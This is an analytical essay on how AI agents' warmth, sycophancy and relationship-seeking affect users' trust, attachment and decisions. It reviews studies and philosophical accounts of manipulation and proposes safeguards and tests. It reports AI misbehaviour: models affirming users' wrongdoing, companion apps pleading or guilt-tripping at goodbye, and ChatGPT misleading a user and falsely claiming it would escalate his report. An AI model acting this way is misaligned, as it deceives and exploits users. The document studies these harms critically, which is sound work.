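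These explanations are reasonable but untested, and the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The quiz measured whether people accepted an answer. The closest equivalent in the budget experiment is the decision, on which warmth had no detectable effect. The two clearest effects of warmth, more agreement in the quiz and less persuasion in the budget experiment, had p-values of .030 and .031, so either might not replicate. Participants in both experiments also rated the neutral chatbot above the midpoint for warmth. Both experiments therefore compared a fairly warm agent with a warmer one, and a cold agent might have produced a larger difference.

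The warm style did not significantly raise trust in the budget experiment. Unchanged trust ratings do not show that a style has no influence, and higher trust would not prove that people's decisions had changed, so a designer has to measure both trust and decisions.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Many people ask an agent questions whose answers can't be looked up, such as whether they owe somebody an apology. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and 11 language models respond to such questions. The models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceptive or illegal behavior. If people approved of 40 actions in 100, the models would approve of about 60.

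In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit said that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. The Reddit users were plainly right in this case, but strangers there may be harsher than a friend would be, which could explain part of the gap between their replies and the model's.

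The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. A single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and to repair a conflict with another person. According to the preprint of the same study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and thought they were more likely to use it again. As a possible partial explanation, the preprint reports that the sycophantic replies less often mentioned the other person or considered that person's point of view.

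These results should concern any company that judges its agent by satisfaction or repeat visits, since the agent that scored better on both also left people less willing to make up with the other person. But the experiments measured willingness, and people do not always do what they intend. An apology is also not always due, and someone who blames themselves for a partner's bad behaviour may need an adviser who takes their side.

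### Can people recognise sycophancy?

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed a questionnaire for conversations like these, in which no known answer exists to compare with the agent's reply. In three studies, 877 people read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. Factor analysis reduced the original 30 items to eight, in three groups:

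- Uncritical agreement covers supporting the user's viewpoint without disagreeing or questioning assumptions.
- Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement covers enthusiasm about the conversation and the user.

Chatbots that the researchers had instructed to flatter the user scored clearly higher on the scale than chatbots instructed to challenge the user. The averages were 4.09 and 2.70 out of 5 in the second study, and 3.94 and 2.92 in the third. The table shows how the ratings correlated with trust and perceived empathy in both studies.

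| Rating of the chatbot | Correlation with trust | Correlation with empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −.01 and .02 | .34 and .34 |
| Obsequiousness | −.26 and −.34 | .09 and −.06 |
| Excitement | .24 and .25 | .45 and .45 |

Readers distrusted obvious flattery, but uncritical agreement, which is probably more likely to mislead people than flattery, was unrelated to trust. Readers also tended to see an agreeing chatbot as empathetic. A designer who removes the obvious flattery but leaves the agreement could therefore make an agent more trusted without improving its advice.

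In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a sycophantic model more, but the readers in these studies trusted sycophantic chatbots about the same or slightly less, possibly because they were judging flattery aimed at somebody else. People may notice flattery less easily, or mind it less, when they are the ones being flattered. Nobody has tested this directly with the scale.

Because the scale does not rely on correct answers, a chatbot that supports a user who happens to be right gets a high score for uncritical agreement. A company should therefore use the scale to compare versions of an agent on the same conversations, and not treat a single score as proof of a fault. Rehani and colleagues also had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations. The models' scores differed even more between the two kinds of chatbot than people's scores did, so the two sets of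 scores are not interchangeable.

### Attachment over several weeks

Attachment takes longer to develop than trust in a single answer. The most worrying form is emotional dependence, in which a person needs the agent in order to cope and becomes distressed without it. It can develop with ordinary assistants as well as companion apps. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33 percent of 2,028 adults, sampled to represent the UK population, had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT.

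*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The latest version of the paper reports no significant effects of these assignments. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use.

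The researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot, so the link with heavy use is not evidence that the chatbot caused these problems. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, and the extra use may or may not make them lonelier. The finding that the engaging voice had no effect is better evidence about style, but only about that voice over four weeks.

A smaller trial of 183 people had a similar result. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) found that using a companion chatbot for 21 days had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had a greater influence on their interactions with family and friends. People who wanted more social connection were more likely to see it that way, but lonelier people were not.

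### Varying the dose

Kirk and colleagues controlled style much more precisely, using a steering vector to make Llama 3.1 70B seek or avoid a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user as a person. The vector's strength ranged from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (most sociable), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. An earlier test with 297 people confirmed that they noticed the differences and that the replies remained coherent.

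The researchers assigned each of the 2,028 participants one of five strengths and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly chose whether each person would discuss emotional matters or UK politics, and whether the model had access to earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people talked to a model only once, for comparison.

The table gives average differences on scales from 0 to 100. The middle column compares all models with positive strengths to all models with negative strengths, not to the unsteered model.

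| Participants' rating | Relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding model | Emotional instead of political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Felt understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable with disclosure | +2.5 | +6.7 |

Relationship-seeking made people feel better about the model without making it more helpful. It also increased separation distress, the sadness people felt when conversations ended, by 6.0 points. Both appeal and attachment peaked at moderate levels of relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was already at about +0.28 on their scale.

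The topic affected reliance more than the model's style did, and the gap between topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The study measured reliance by asking people whether they wanted to discuss problems with the model between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. The measure does not record whether the advice was good, so a high score does not necessarily mean overreliance. A company that keeps its agent's style neutral but encourages people to confide in it should still expect them to rely on it more.

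### Liking less and wanting more

Kirk and colleagues focused on the difference between liking an experience and wanting to continue it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep scrolling through an app they no longer enjoy. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking models had fallen and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen. Separation distress increased over the same weeks.

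The researchers also found that people's sense of being understood declined, and declined faster with relationship-seeking models. One would expect the opposite in a growing friendship. They conclude that such models can create a desire for company without satisfying it. Participants who had used these models were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and saw the AI as relatively more like a friend than a tool.

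The evidence for the fall in engagement is stronger than the evidence on separation distress, since participants gave a rating after every conversation. Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all conditions, and relationship-seeking added only 0.6 points a week for each unit of strength (p = .045). Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it could reflect either attachment or regret at the end of a pleasant routine. The results are an early sign of the pattern that Kirk and colleagues describe, but they fall far short of showing that the models caused serious dependence.

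The trial shows why a short test can mislead a designer. If the airline compared two agents in a single session, the sociable agent's advantage would be nearly three times as large as it was after a month.

### Comfort, disclosure and persistence

An agreeable manner also has benefits. People who felt understood by the relationship-seeking model had a better experience. Their own reports are good evidence of this, because comfort is a feeling, but much weaker evidence of lasting improvement. Kirk and colleagues cite earlier accounts of better mood, less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts among people who talk to AI, but four weeks of use in their own trial had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. An agent may still help someone through a bad evening, even if they are no better a month later.

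Disclosure can benefit users or put them at risk. A health chatbot cannot give good advice to someone who hides their symptoms, and Byeon and colleagues cite a study in which patients gave longer responses to a mental health chatbot with a conscientious personality. Kirk and colleagues relied on self-report instead, asking people how comfortable they felt about sharing. The average was 68 out of 100 across all conditions, higher than for any other measure of attachment. People were thus fairly willing to confide even in models that avoided a relationship, and what they confide may end up on a company's servers.

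There is less evidence that a likeable agent helps people persist with a task. In Rahman and Desai's travel experiment, people did not finish more plans with the best-liked agent, but a ten-minute task is too short to show whether an encouraging manner would keep somebody practising a language or doing physiotherapy exercises for months.

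## When a chosen style becomes manipulation

A coach may use the same encouraging words to keep a patient doing physiotherapy exercises as a companion app uses to keep a lonely person chatting past midnight. Many people would call only the app manipulative, but philosophers have found the difference hard to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), writers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, but disagree about which of the remaining kinds of influence count. A reasonable working definition is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of informing it. A conversation can do one without the other.

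In an invented example, Tomas, a widower who lives alone, is booking his one trip of the year, to see his sister. From his earlier chats, the airline's software has inferred that he is sociable and lonely, so it gives him a cheerful agent that jokes with him and asks after his sister by name. Near the end, the agent offers him membership of a travel club and describes it truthfully. The club costs €90 a year and takes €25 off each trip, so joining would leave Tomas €65 worse off. He has enjoyed the chat, and he joins.

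### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. A manipulator can do this by lying, but also by playing on emotions or mental shortcuts without planting a false belief.

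Tomas can see that the agent is cheerful, but not that the airline chose a cheerful agent because he seemed lonely. If the airline did this to make him easier to sell to, the sale is manipulation on this account. If the agent is equally cheerful with everybody, the charge of manipulation is much weaker, because nobody has targeted him.

The philosopher Klenk objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be completely open. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. The guilt trip is obvious, but she still cancels the holiday. In another, a woman approaching thirty sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

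Klenk also points out that, on the hidden-influence account, a trick stops being manipulation if the victim notices it, even though the manipulator has done nothing differently. He worries that this shifts responsibility onto victims and encourages governments to educate the public instead of restricting companies. Susser and colleagues have a partial answer, since they distinguish trying to manipulate someone from succeeding. If Tomas saw through the airline's plan, the airline would still have tried to manipulate him. That answer doesn't cover the father, who gets his way without hiding anything.

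### Bypassing reason

On another account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition covers subliminal messages and hypnosis as films portray them, but almost no everyday tactics. Tomas read the price and made a decision, so the agent did not bypass his reason in this sense.

A looser version counts any influence that does not work by giving reasons as manipulative. This covers the cheerful agent, but also a job applicant who dresses up for an interview, since one smart outfit is poor evidence of what somebody is like at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as an example of influence that would be odd to call manipulative. One could reply that emotions are sometimes good reasons, but then one needs to know which emotional appeals are legitimate, which is nearly the original question.

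A further problem is that a chosen style can influence people through their reasoning. A politician may add biblical references to his speeches so that religious voters will conclude that he is like them. This works only because the voters infer that he shares their values and vote accordingly. Personality matching could work in the same way if Tomas concludes that someone so much like him must understand what he needs.

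Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as interfering with people's reasoning, whether or not the manipulator bypasses it. In Massimo Renzo's version, which the encyclopedia describes, the manipulator uses people's ability to reason to make them respond worse to the reasons they have. The €65 is a reason for Tomas not to join. If the airline uses the jokes to distract him from it, the sale counts as manipulation under Renzo's definition.

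### Exploiting a weakness

In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition fits the sale to Tomas most directly, because the airline chose the agent's manner to suit his loneliness, and it applies whether or not he knows that.

Rudinow's definition does not make clear what counts as a weakness. Wanting company is not a defect, and a café with a communal table also profits from it. But the café gives lonely customers some of the company they came for, while the airline uses the same wish to sell Tomas something unrelated. The definition also does not make clear what deception and playing on weakness have in common.

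Klenk's own account tries to identify what cases of manipulation have in common. A manipulator wants someone to do something and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals to that person their reasons for doing it. Klenk first called such influence "careless", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he now prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully. The airline is indifferent in this sense if it would use the cheerful agent wherever that sold more memberships, whether or not customers understood the cost. The definition is broad enough to include parents who distract a small child instead of explaining, which Klenk accepts because he thinks manipulation is often permissible.

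The table applies each account to the sale.

| Account of manipulation | The airline hides the matching | The airline explains the matching to Tomas first |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the airline meant to exploit his loneliness | No |
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No |
| Interfering with reasoning | Yes, if the airline used the chat to distract him from the cost | Yes, if the airline still used it that way |
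| Deception or playing on a weakness | Yes | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if the airline cared only about sales | Probably not, if the airline explained so that he could judge the offer |

### A gloomy agent that asks for donations

Style can influence a decision by taking the place of reasons. For example, a user may take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge and never look at the evidence. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on charitable giving that tested several such cues.

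In one study, 360 people in the EU and the UK each talked for three minutes to an agent named Alex, which ran on GPT-4o and collected money for an invented wildlife charity. Alex's eight versions were each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then received a virtual €10 and decided how much of it to give.

The eight personalities made no significant difference to donations (p = .07). When Genç and colleagues compared the traits one at a time, only pessimism came close to having a significant effect. People gave somewhat more to the pessimistic agents (p = .05), but this trait accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in donations. Participants trusted the pessimistic agents less, thought them less competent and felt worse after talking to them.

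Genç and colleagues conclude that agents can exploit psychological vulnerabilities, and they propose the term "affective dark patterns" for designs that do this through emotion. They suggest that the pessimistic agents put people in a bad mood, which people then tried to relieve by doing something kind. They did not test this explanation, and their data fit it poorly. Participants gave about €0.52 more for each additional point on the mood scale and about €0.97 more for each additional point of trust in the agent. Pessimism lowered both mood and trust, yet donations rose slightly. It may have worked through something the researchers did not measure, or the small rise may be due to chance.

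A second measure, in which participants divided €10 between Alex's charity and their own favourite, supports the sceptical reading. The pessimistic, submissive and emotional agent got the largest share for its charity, but the pessimistic, authoritative and emotional agent got one of the two smallest. If pessimism reliably increased donations, both should have done well.

The experiment did not isolate style from content either. The prompts told pessimistic agents to dwell on loss and death and never mention hope, while optimistic agents told success stories. If animals really are dying, that is a reason to give as well as a cause of sadness. All eight prompts also told the agent to fabricate realistic data or stories, which would deceive a real charity's donors whatever the tone.

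The competence ratings are better evidence that a cue can take the place of reasons. Participants rated the rational agents 0.36 points more competent than the emotional ones. An earlier check had found that the rational agents used many more numbers, and their prompts had told them to invent their data. Participants therefore gave the agents credit for sounding well informed, though they did not donate detectably more as a result.

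The result for authority is hard to interpret because, in a separate test with 193 people, only 59 percent correctly identified whether an agent was meant to be authoritative or submissive, compared with 89 percent for optimism and pessimism. An authoritative style might affect donations if people noticed it.

### Messages fitted to a personality

A company can also infer a user's personality and tailor its messages to it. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy whose methods caused a scandal in 2018, made the best-known attempt. A personality quiz on Facebook gave it access to data on the quiz-takers and their friends, perhaps 87 million people. Its chief executive boasted that it could predict the Big Five traits of every adult American and choose advertisements accordingly. Nobody has shown that this targeting changed the result of an election.

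Language models have made such tailoring much easier, since a model can write a different message for every profile. Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale*, had ChatGPT write messages for different psychological profiles, including personality traits. Across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, matched messages were more persuasive than unmatched ones. Much of this evidence is people's own ratings of the messages, which are easier to shift than their behaviour.

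Larger studies have found that personalization has much less effect. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, some of them tailored using the recipient's personal data. The messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones worked no better than the others. In experiments by Hackenburg et al. (2025), nearly 77,000 people discussed politics with language models. Personalization made the models only slightly more persuasive, while further training and better prompts made a much larger difference. The methods that most increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate.

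These large studies tailored messages mainly to people's background and political views, so they do not directly contradict the findings on personality, but they make large effects from personality targeting less likely, at least in politics. The flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues also makes large effects less likely, since the neutral, untailored assistant persuaded people most.

A targeted message that fails can still be an attempt to manipulate, but evidence of how well such messages work should affect how much a regulator or designer worries about them. On present evidence, a persuasive agent that gets its facts wrong is a greater danger than one that has estimated a user's extraversion.

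Targeting temporary moods may be more serious than targeting stable traits. Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 newspaper report that, according to internal documents, Facebook could detect when teenagers felt "defeated", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. Tomas's loneliness is closer to a temporary mood than to a Big Five trait, and the large political studies did not test whether loneliness makes people easier to persuade.

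### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A third kind of influence puts emotional pressure on users to keep talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Many users close the app without saying goodbye, but in three sets of chatbot conversations, 12 to 23 percent contained a farewell. In very long conversations, the figure could exceed half. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still respond.

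The researchers tested six popular apps, sending 200 goodbyes to each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversation, with four messages before the goodbye. Two of the researchers then read the apps' replies and found emotional manipulation in 59 percent of those from PolyBuzz, 57 percent from Talkie, 31 percent from Replika, 26.5 percent from Character.ai and 13.5 percent from Chai. The average for these five was 37.4 percent. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing.

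In an experiment to measure the effects, 1,161 people chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. They then said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on those from the apps. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows how common each tactic was among the apps' manipulative replies, and what participants did after receiving it in the experiment.

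| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Wording in the experiment | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye, for comparison | – | "Goodbye and take care" | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
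| Pressing for an answer | 20% | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Hinting at something worth staying for | 16% | "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Pretending to restrain the user | 13% | "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | – | – |

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain goodbye. According to the paper, they increased engagement up to 14 times, but the baseline was almost zero. The most effective tactic added about 80 seconds and three or four messages. Some of those messages were almost unavoidable, because someone who hears that there is "one more thing" has to write back to learn what it is. Participants had also been told to say goodbye, so some may not have been in a hurry to leave.

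Even so, statistical analysis found no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. It linked the hint of "one more thing" to curiosity, and extra messages after all five tactics to anger. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that 75 percent of users had repeated that they were leaving. One wrote impatiently, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". About 43 percent replied politely, and some reassured the companion or offered to come back later.

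A later experiment found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the tactic doesn't depend on a long relationship. In another, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated the imaginary app that sent it. On a scale from 0 to 100, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a plain goodbye, 70 after the plea not to leave, 74 after the pretended restraint and 43 after the hint. The result for the hint was not detectably different from that for the plain goodbye. People rated the hint as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but they didn't hold it against the company. A company that watched only for complaints would therefore miss the hint, even though it kept people longest.

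These results challenge the idea that manipulation must be hidden. The plea "Please don't leave, I need you!" is overt, and users often saw what was happening and stayed to argue or be polite. The weakness account explains this better, since the plea exploits people's reluctance to leave someone who is upset. Susser and colleagues could answer that the company's reason for the plea, to keep people on the app, is still hidden.

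Eighty seconds is a small loss, but no one has yet measured how years of such farewells affect a person. Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is a loss of autonomy, the ability to make decisions for reasons one recognises as one's own. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply that researchers would have to test whether online manipulation causes this loss. The farewell experiments measured time, messages and emotions, so they don't show whether it does.

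### Guilt trips that nobody wrote

De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether a designer wrote replies such as "I need you!" into a companion app. The replies could come from developers' prompts, fine-tuning or training the model to maximise some measure of success.

That last possibility doesn't require a designer who intends to manipulate users. Suppose a company scores each reply to a goodbye by how many messages the user sends afterwards. Based on the averages from the experiment, a plain goodbye would score 0.23 and the hint of "one more thing" would score 3.60. If the model produced the hint by accident a few times, training on these scores could soon make it a regular reply, even if no employee had ever written or read one.

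Training on users' approval can have a similar effect. Users may give a thumbs-up to affectionate replies, and a model that learns to sound attached mid-conversation may also sound hurt at the end. OpenAI partly blamed users' ratings for the flattery in the GPT-4o update it withdrew. Such training would probably not favour the pleading or the pretended restraint, which people disliked, but it would be less likely to remove the hint, which they hardly resented.

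Role-play is another possible cause. Several of these apps offer large numbers of characters, many of them user-created. A model playing a jealous lover may describe grabbing the user's arm because characters in stories do this. No public evidence shows which of these causes produced the farewells in the audit.

Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intent, so it excludes a guilt trip that nobody planned. The user would find this strange, since the words and their effect are the same either way. One response is to look for the intent in the company, which meant to keep people talking and chose a training method that would do it, without caring what the model said to them. That is enough to count as manipulation on Klenk's account, and it seems a fair description of the company's responsibility.

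Another response is to drop intent altogether. The Cardiff University blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes looking at all non-accidental influence, including that of recommender systems and generative AI. This avoids having to decide whether software can intend anything, but it still requires separating manipulation from other non-accidental influence.

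Freel, Pias and colleagues, in *The Influence of AI Personality on User Compliance and Ethical Behavior*, suggest asking whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. Developers choose an agent's tone and can test how users respond to it, so they can't easily claim they didn't foresee the harm. To support this argument, Freel and colleagues proposed an experiment in which friendly, neutral or authoritative agents would ask people to share health data, alter a community vote and lie to the researcher, but their paper doesn't yet report any results. For farewells, the audit now provides such evidence, so a company that has read it and keeps the same replies is choosing to keep them, however they first arose.

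### Every agent has some style

The main objection to calling any of this manipulation is that an agent has to use some style. A flat, formal manner affects people too, and may put off a nervous customer who needs help. Even a model without personality instructions has a manner, which its developers shaped through training. On this view, if influence is unavoidable, a designer may as well choose a pleasant style, especially if users can change it.

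Nudges are small changes in how choices are presented that steer people towards better ones, and their defenders make the same argument. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and patients are more likely to agree to it if they hear that 90 percent of patients survive than if they hear that 10 percent die. Since neither wording is neutral, they argue, the surgeon does nothing wrong by picking one.

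The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The fact that Jones had to bump into some passengers doesn't excuse him for bumping his rival off the train on purpose.

The story shows that a designer cannot justify a style merely by saying that every agent needs one, but it doesn't show that choosing a style deliberately is wrong. Jones acts against his rival, whereas a designer who picks a gentle tone for a bereavement helpline is trying to help callers. Most style choices are more like dressing decently for an interview than shoving someone off a train. The objection therefore works against the view that warmth alone makes an agent manipulative, but it doesn't excuse the airline,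 which had many acceptable styles to choose from and picked the one that would make Tomas easier to sell to.

User choice strengthens the objection only if people know what they are choosing. ChatGPT's users can ask for more warmth, but someone who does so has agreed only to a friendly tone. In the quiz by Yazan and colleagues, a warm chatbot also led people to accept more wrong answers, which users couldn't guess from a setting labelled "warm".

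### What Tomas would need to know

Disclosure is the obvious remedy for hidden influence, but it would not be enough to tell Tomas that he is talking to software, which he already knows. He doesn't know that the airline inferred his loneliness and chose the agent's manner because of it. Telling him would remove the secrecy, and he might then discount some of the charm. But it would not necessarily stop the agent's manner from influencing him, as the case of the daughter who cancelled her trip to New York shows.

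Choice helps a customer if he can use it, so he should be able to switch to a plainer agent without losing his booking or paying a higher fare. It is also better to offer the plainer agent before the chat than at the end, when he may not want to seem rude. Companion apps could let new users decide in advance that a goodbye ends the conversation.

It also matters who gains. Tomas loses €65 in the first year, and the airline gains his membership fee. If he made six trips a year, the club would save him €60, and the same jokes would look much more innocent. But a benefit to the user doesn't rule out manipulation. The father who frightened his daughter out of her holiday also thought he was protecting her. Susser and colleagues accept that the good manipulation does can sometimes justify it, but they still consider it manipulation and think the good has to outweigh a real harm.

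A more demanding test is whether Tomas would endorse the influence once he understood it. Suppose the airline wrote to him a week later that it had given him a cheerful agent because he seemed lonely, and lonely customers buy more memberships. He would probably feel played, which Susser and colleagues describe as the typical reaction of people who discover they have been manipulated. A language learner who had asked for a strict, nagging tutor would not feel this way on learning that the nagging was deliberate.

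People's approval of an agent's style is less reliable after they have become attached to the agent. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year may approve of its pleading because the relationship has changed what they want. It is better to ask people before the relationship starts, and to also ask those who have stopped using the app, since a survey of current users leaves out anyone who came to regret using it and quit.

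The airline could keep the agent's jokes but stop using loneliness to choose its manner. The agent could also tell Tomas, before he pays, that the club will cost him €65 more than it saves if he takes one trip a year. He might still join because he likes the idea of belonging to a club, and that would be his own decision.

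## Design safeguards and legal limits

The airline could protect Tomas by no longer using his loneliness, but most safeguards have to work for customers the company has inferred nothing about. There is little evidence that these safeguards work, and much of it concerns something other than manipulation.

### Defaults, controls and hedges

Rahman and Desai's participants liked their medium agent best, which makes a moderate personality the obvious default, but it is not clearly the safest. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, appeal and attachment both peaked at moderate levels of relationship-seeking, so a company that picks the best-liked setting may also make its agent hard to stop using. A designer worried about dependence could set the agent a little below that peak and accept slightly lower ratings. No trial has compared defaults chosen this way.

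Varying the tone with the task has somewhat better support. Shi and colleagues trained models to be firm about mistakes and warm about personal troubles, and these models were more honest under pressure than uniformly warm ones. This result is about what the models write and doesn't show how users are affected. There is no evidence that user controls protect people. People like adjusting an agent's personality, but someone who is lonely may well make it warmer.

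Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of stated uncertainty in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a study in which 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When its answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

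The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that designers remove "I" from an agent's replies so that users are less inclined to think of it as a person, but given this result, removing the pronoun might also weaken the hedge. A hedge helps only if the agent is more often wrong when it hedges, so the airline should not let a style setting add or remove one.

### Reminders, breaks and profiles

A notice that the agent is a machine can change behaviour. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company and found that purchases fell by about 80 percent when the voice chatbot said at the start that it was a chatbot. Those customers might otherwise have taken it for a person, whereas Tomas already knows that he is talking to software, as did the people who grew attached to the models in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The Future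 of Privacy Forum recommends telling users that an agent cannot feel emotions, but cites no evidence that this reduces dependence.

Any such notice should come from the app, not the agent, because a user whom the agent has misled has no reason to believe its account of its own limits. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands. When he realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him that it would escalate the conversation inside OpenAI for review, which it could not do.

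The Future of Privacy Forum also lists breaks in long sessions, again without evidence. Breaks might have helped Brooks, but they would have done nothing in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where the daily sessions were short, or against a farewell tactic that works within five minutes. An app that suggests a break should also stop the agent from responding with "one more thing" to keep the user talking.

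Limits on inferring personality are justified because matching an agent's style to its user's personality has shown little reliable benefit, so a company gives up little by not building personality profiles. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends asking for consent before personalizing, letting users delete what an agent remembers, and testing that the deleted information is gone and not just temporarily suppressed. It also suggests testing whether an agent attributes sensitive traits to people. These measures don't stop an agent from noticing within a single chat that someone sounds lonely, and they shouldn't, because a kind reply depends on noticing. An airline, for example, needs a narrower rule that lets its agent respond to a customer's mood but not use it to decide what to sell.

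### Testing a new style before release

Because these measures are so uncertain, a company has to test the effects of its own agent's style. The test below compares the new style with the old one on the same underlying questions, changing one thing at a time.

| Step | What testers compare | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | Error rates with no added context | Knowledge or reasoning that the change damaged |
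| Emotional context | The same questions from a sad, angry or hopeful user | Comfort in place of an answer |
| Beliefs | The same questions with a false belief, then with a true one and evidence for it | Sycophancy, and stubbornness when the user is right |
| Pressure | Several messages in which the user insists | An agent that gives way only after its first reply |
| Farewells and confidences | Replies to goodbyes and to lonely users | Guilt trips and encouragement to depend on the agent |
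| Real users | How often people accept right and wrong answers | A style that makes mistakes more convincing |

The farewell step has no correct answers to check against, so its replies need labels. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026) supplies a usable set. Four labels mark replies that reinforce companionship: uncritical agreement, human-like expressions that suggest sentience, keeping the user engaged beyond what they need to know, and presenting AI as better than human alternatives. Four others mark replies that maintain a boundary, for instance by recommending human support or refusing a human role. A language model assigned the labels, so they again need checking against people's judgements.

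The last step is the one companies are most likely to skip, since it requires recruiting people and deliberately showing them some wrong answers. The questions should carry low stakes, and participants should get the right answers afterwards. It matters because the harm depends on two quantities multiplied together:

wrong answers accepted = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that users accept

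Suppose an agent using the old style gives 20 wrong answers in 100, and users accept half of them, or 10. The warm style in Ibrahim and colleagues' study would raise the errors to about 27, and the warmth effect that Yazan and colleagues measured would raise acceptance from 50 to about 67 percent, so users would accept about 18. The two effects come from different experiments and may not combine this simply, but a company that tested only the model would see errors rise by a third and miss that accepted errors had nearly doubled.

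The user test does not need to be very large. About 130 independent judgements of wrong answers per style would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50 to 67 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. More are needed if each participant answers several questions, because judgements from the same person are not independent. Detecting a rise in errors from 20 to 27 percent would take about 570 questions per style if each style were tested on different questions, and fewer if both were tested on the same ones. Before seeing the results, the company should also decide how large an increase it would tolerate, so that good ratings cannot outweigh testers' unease, as they did at OpenAI in April 2025.

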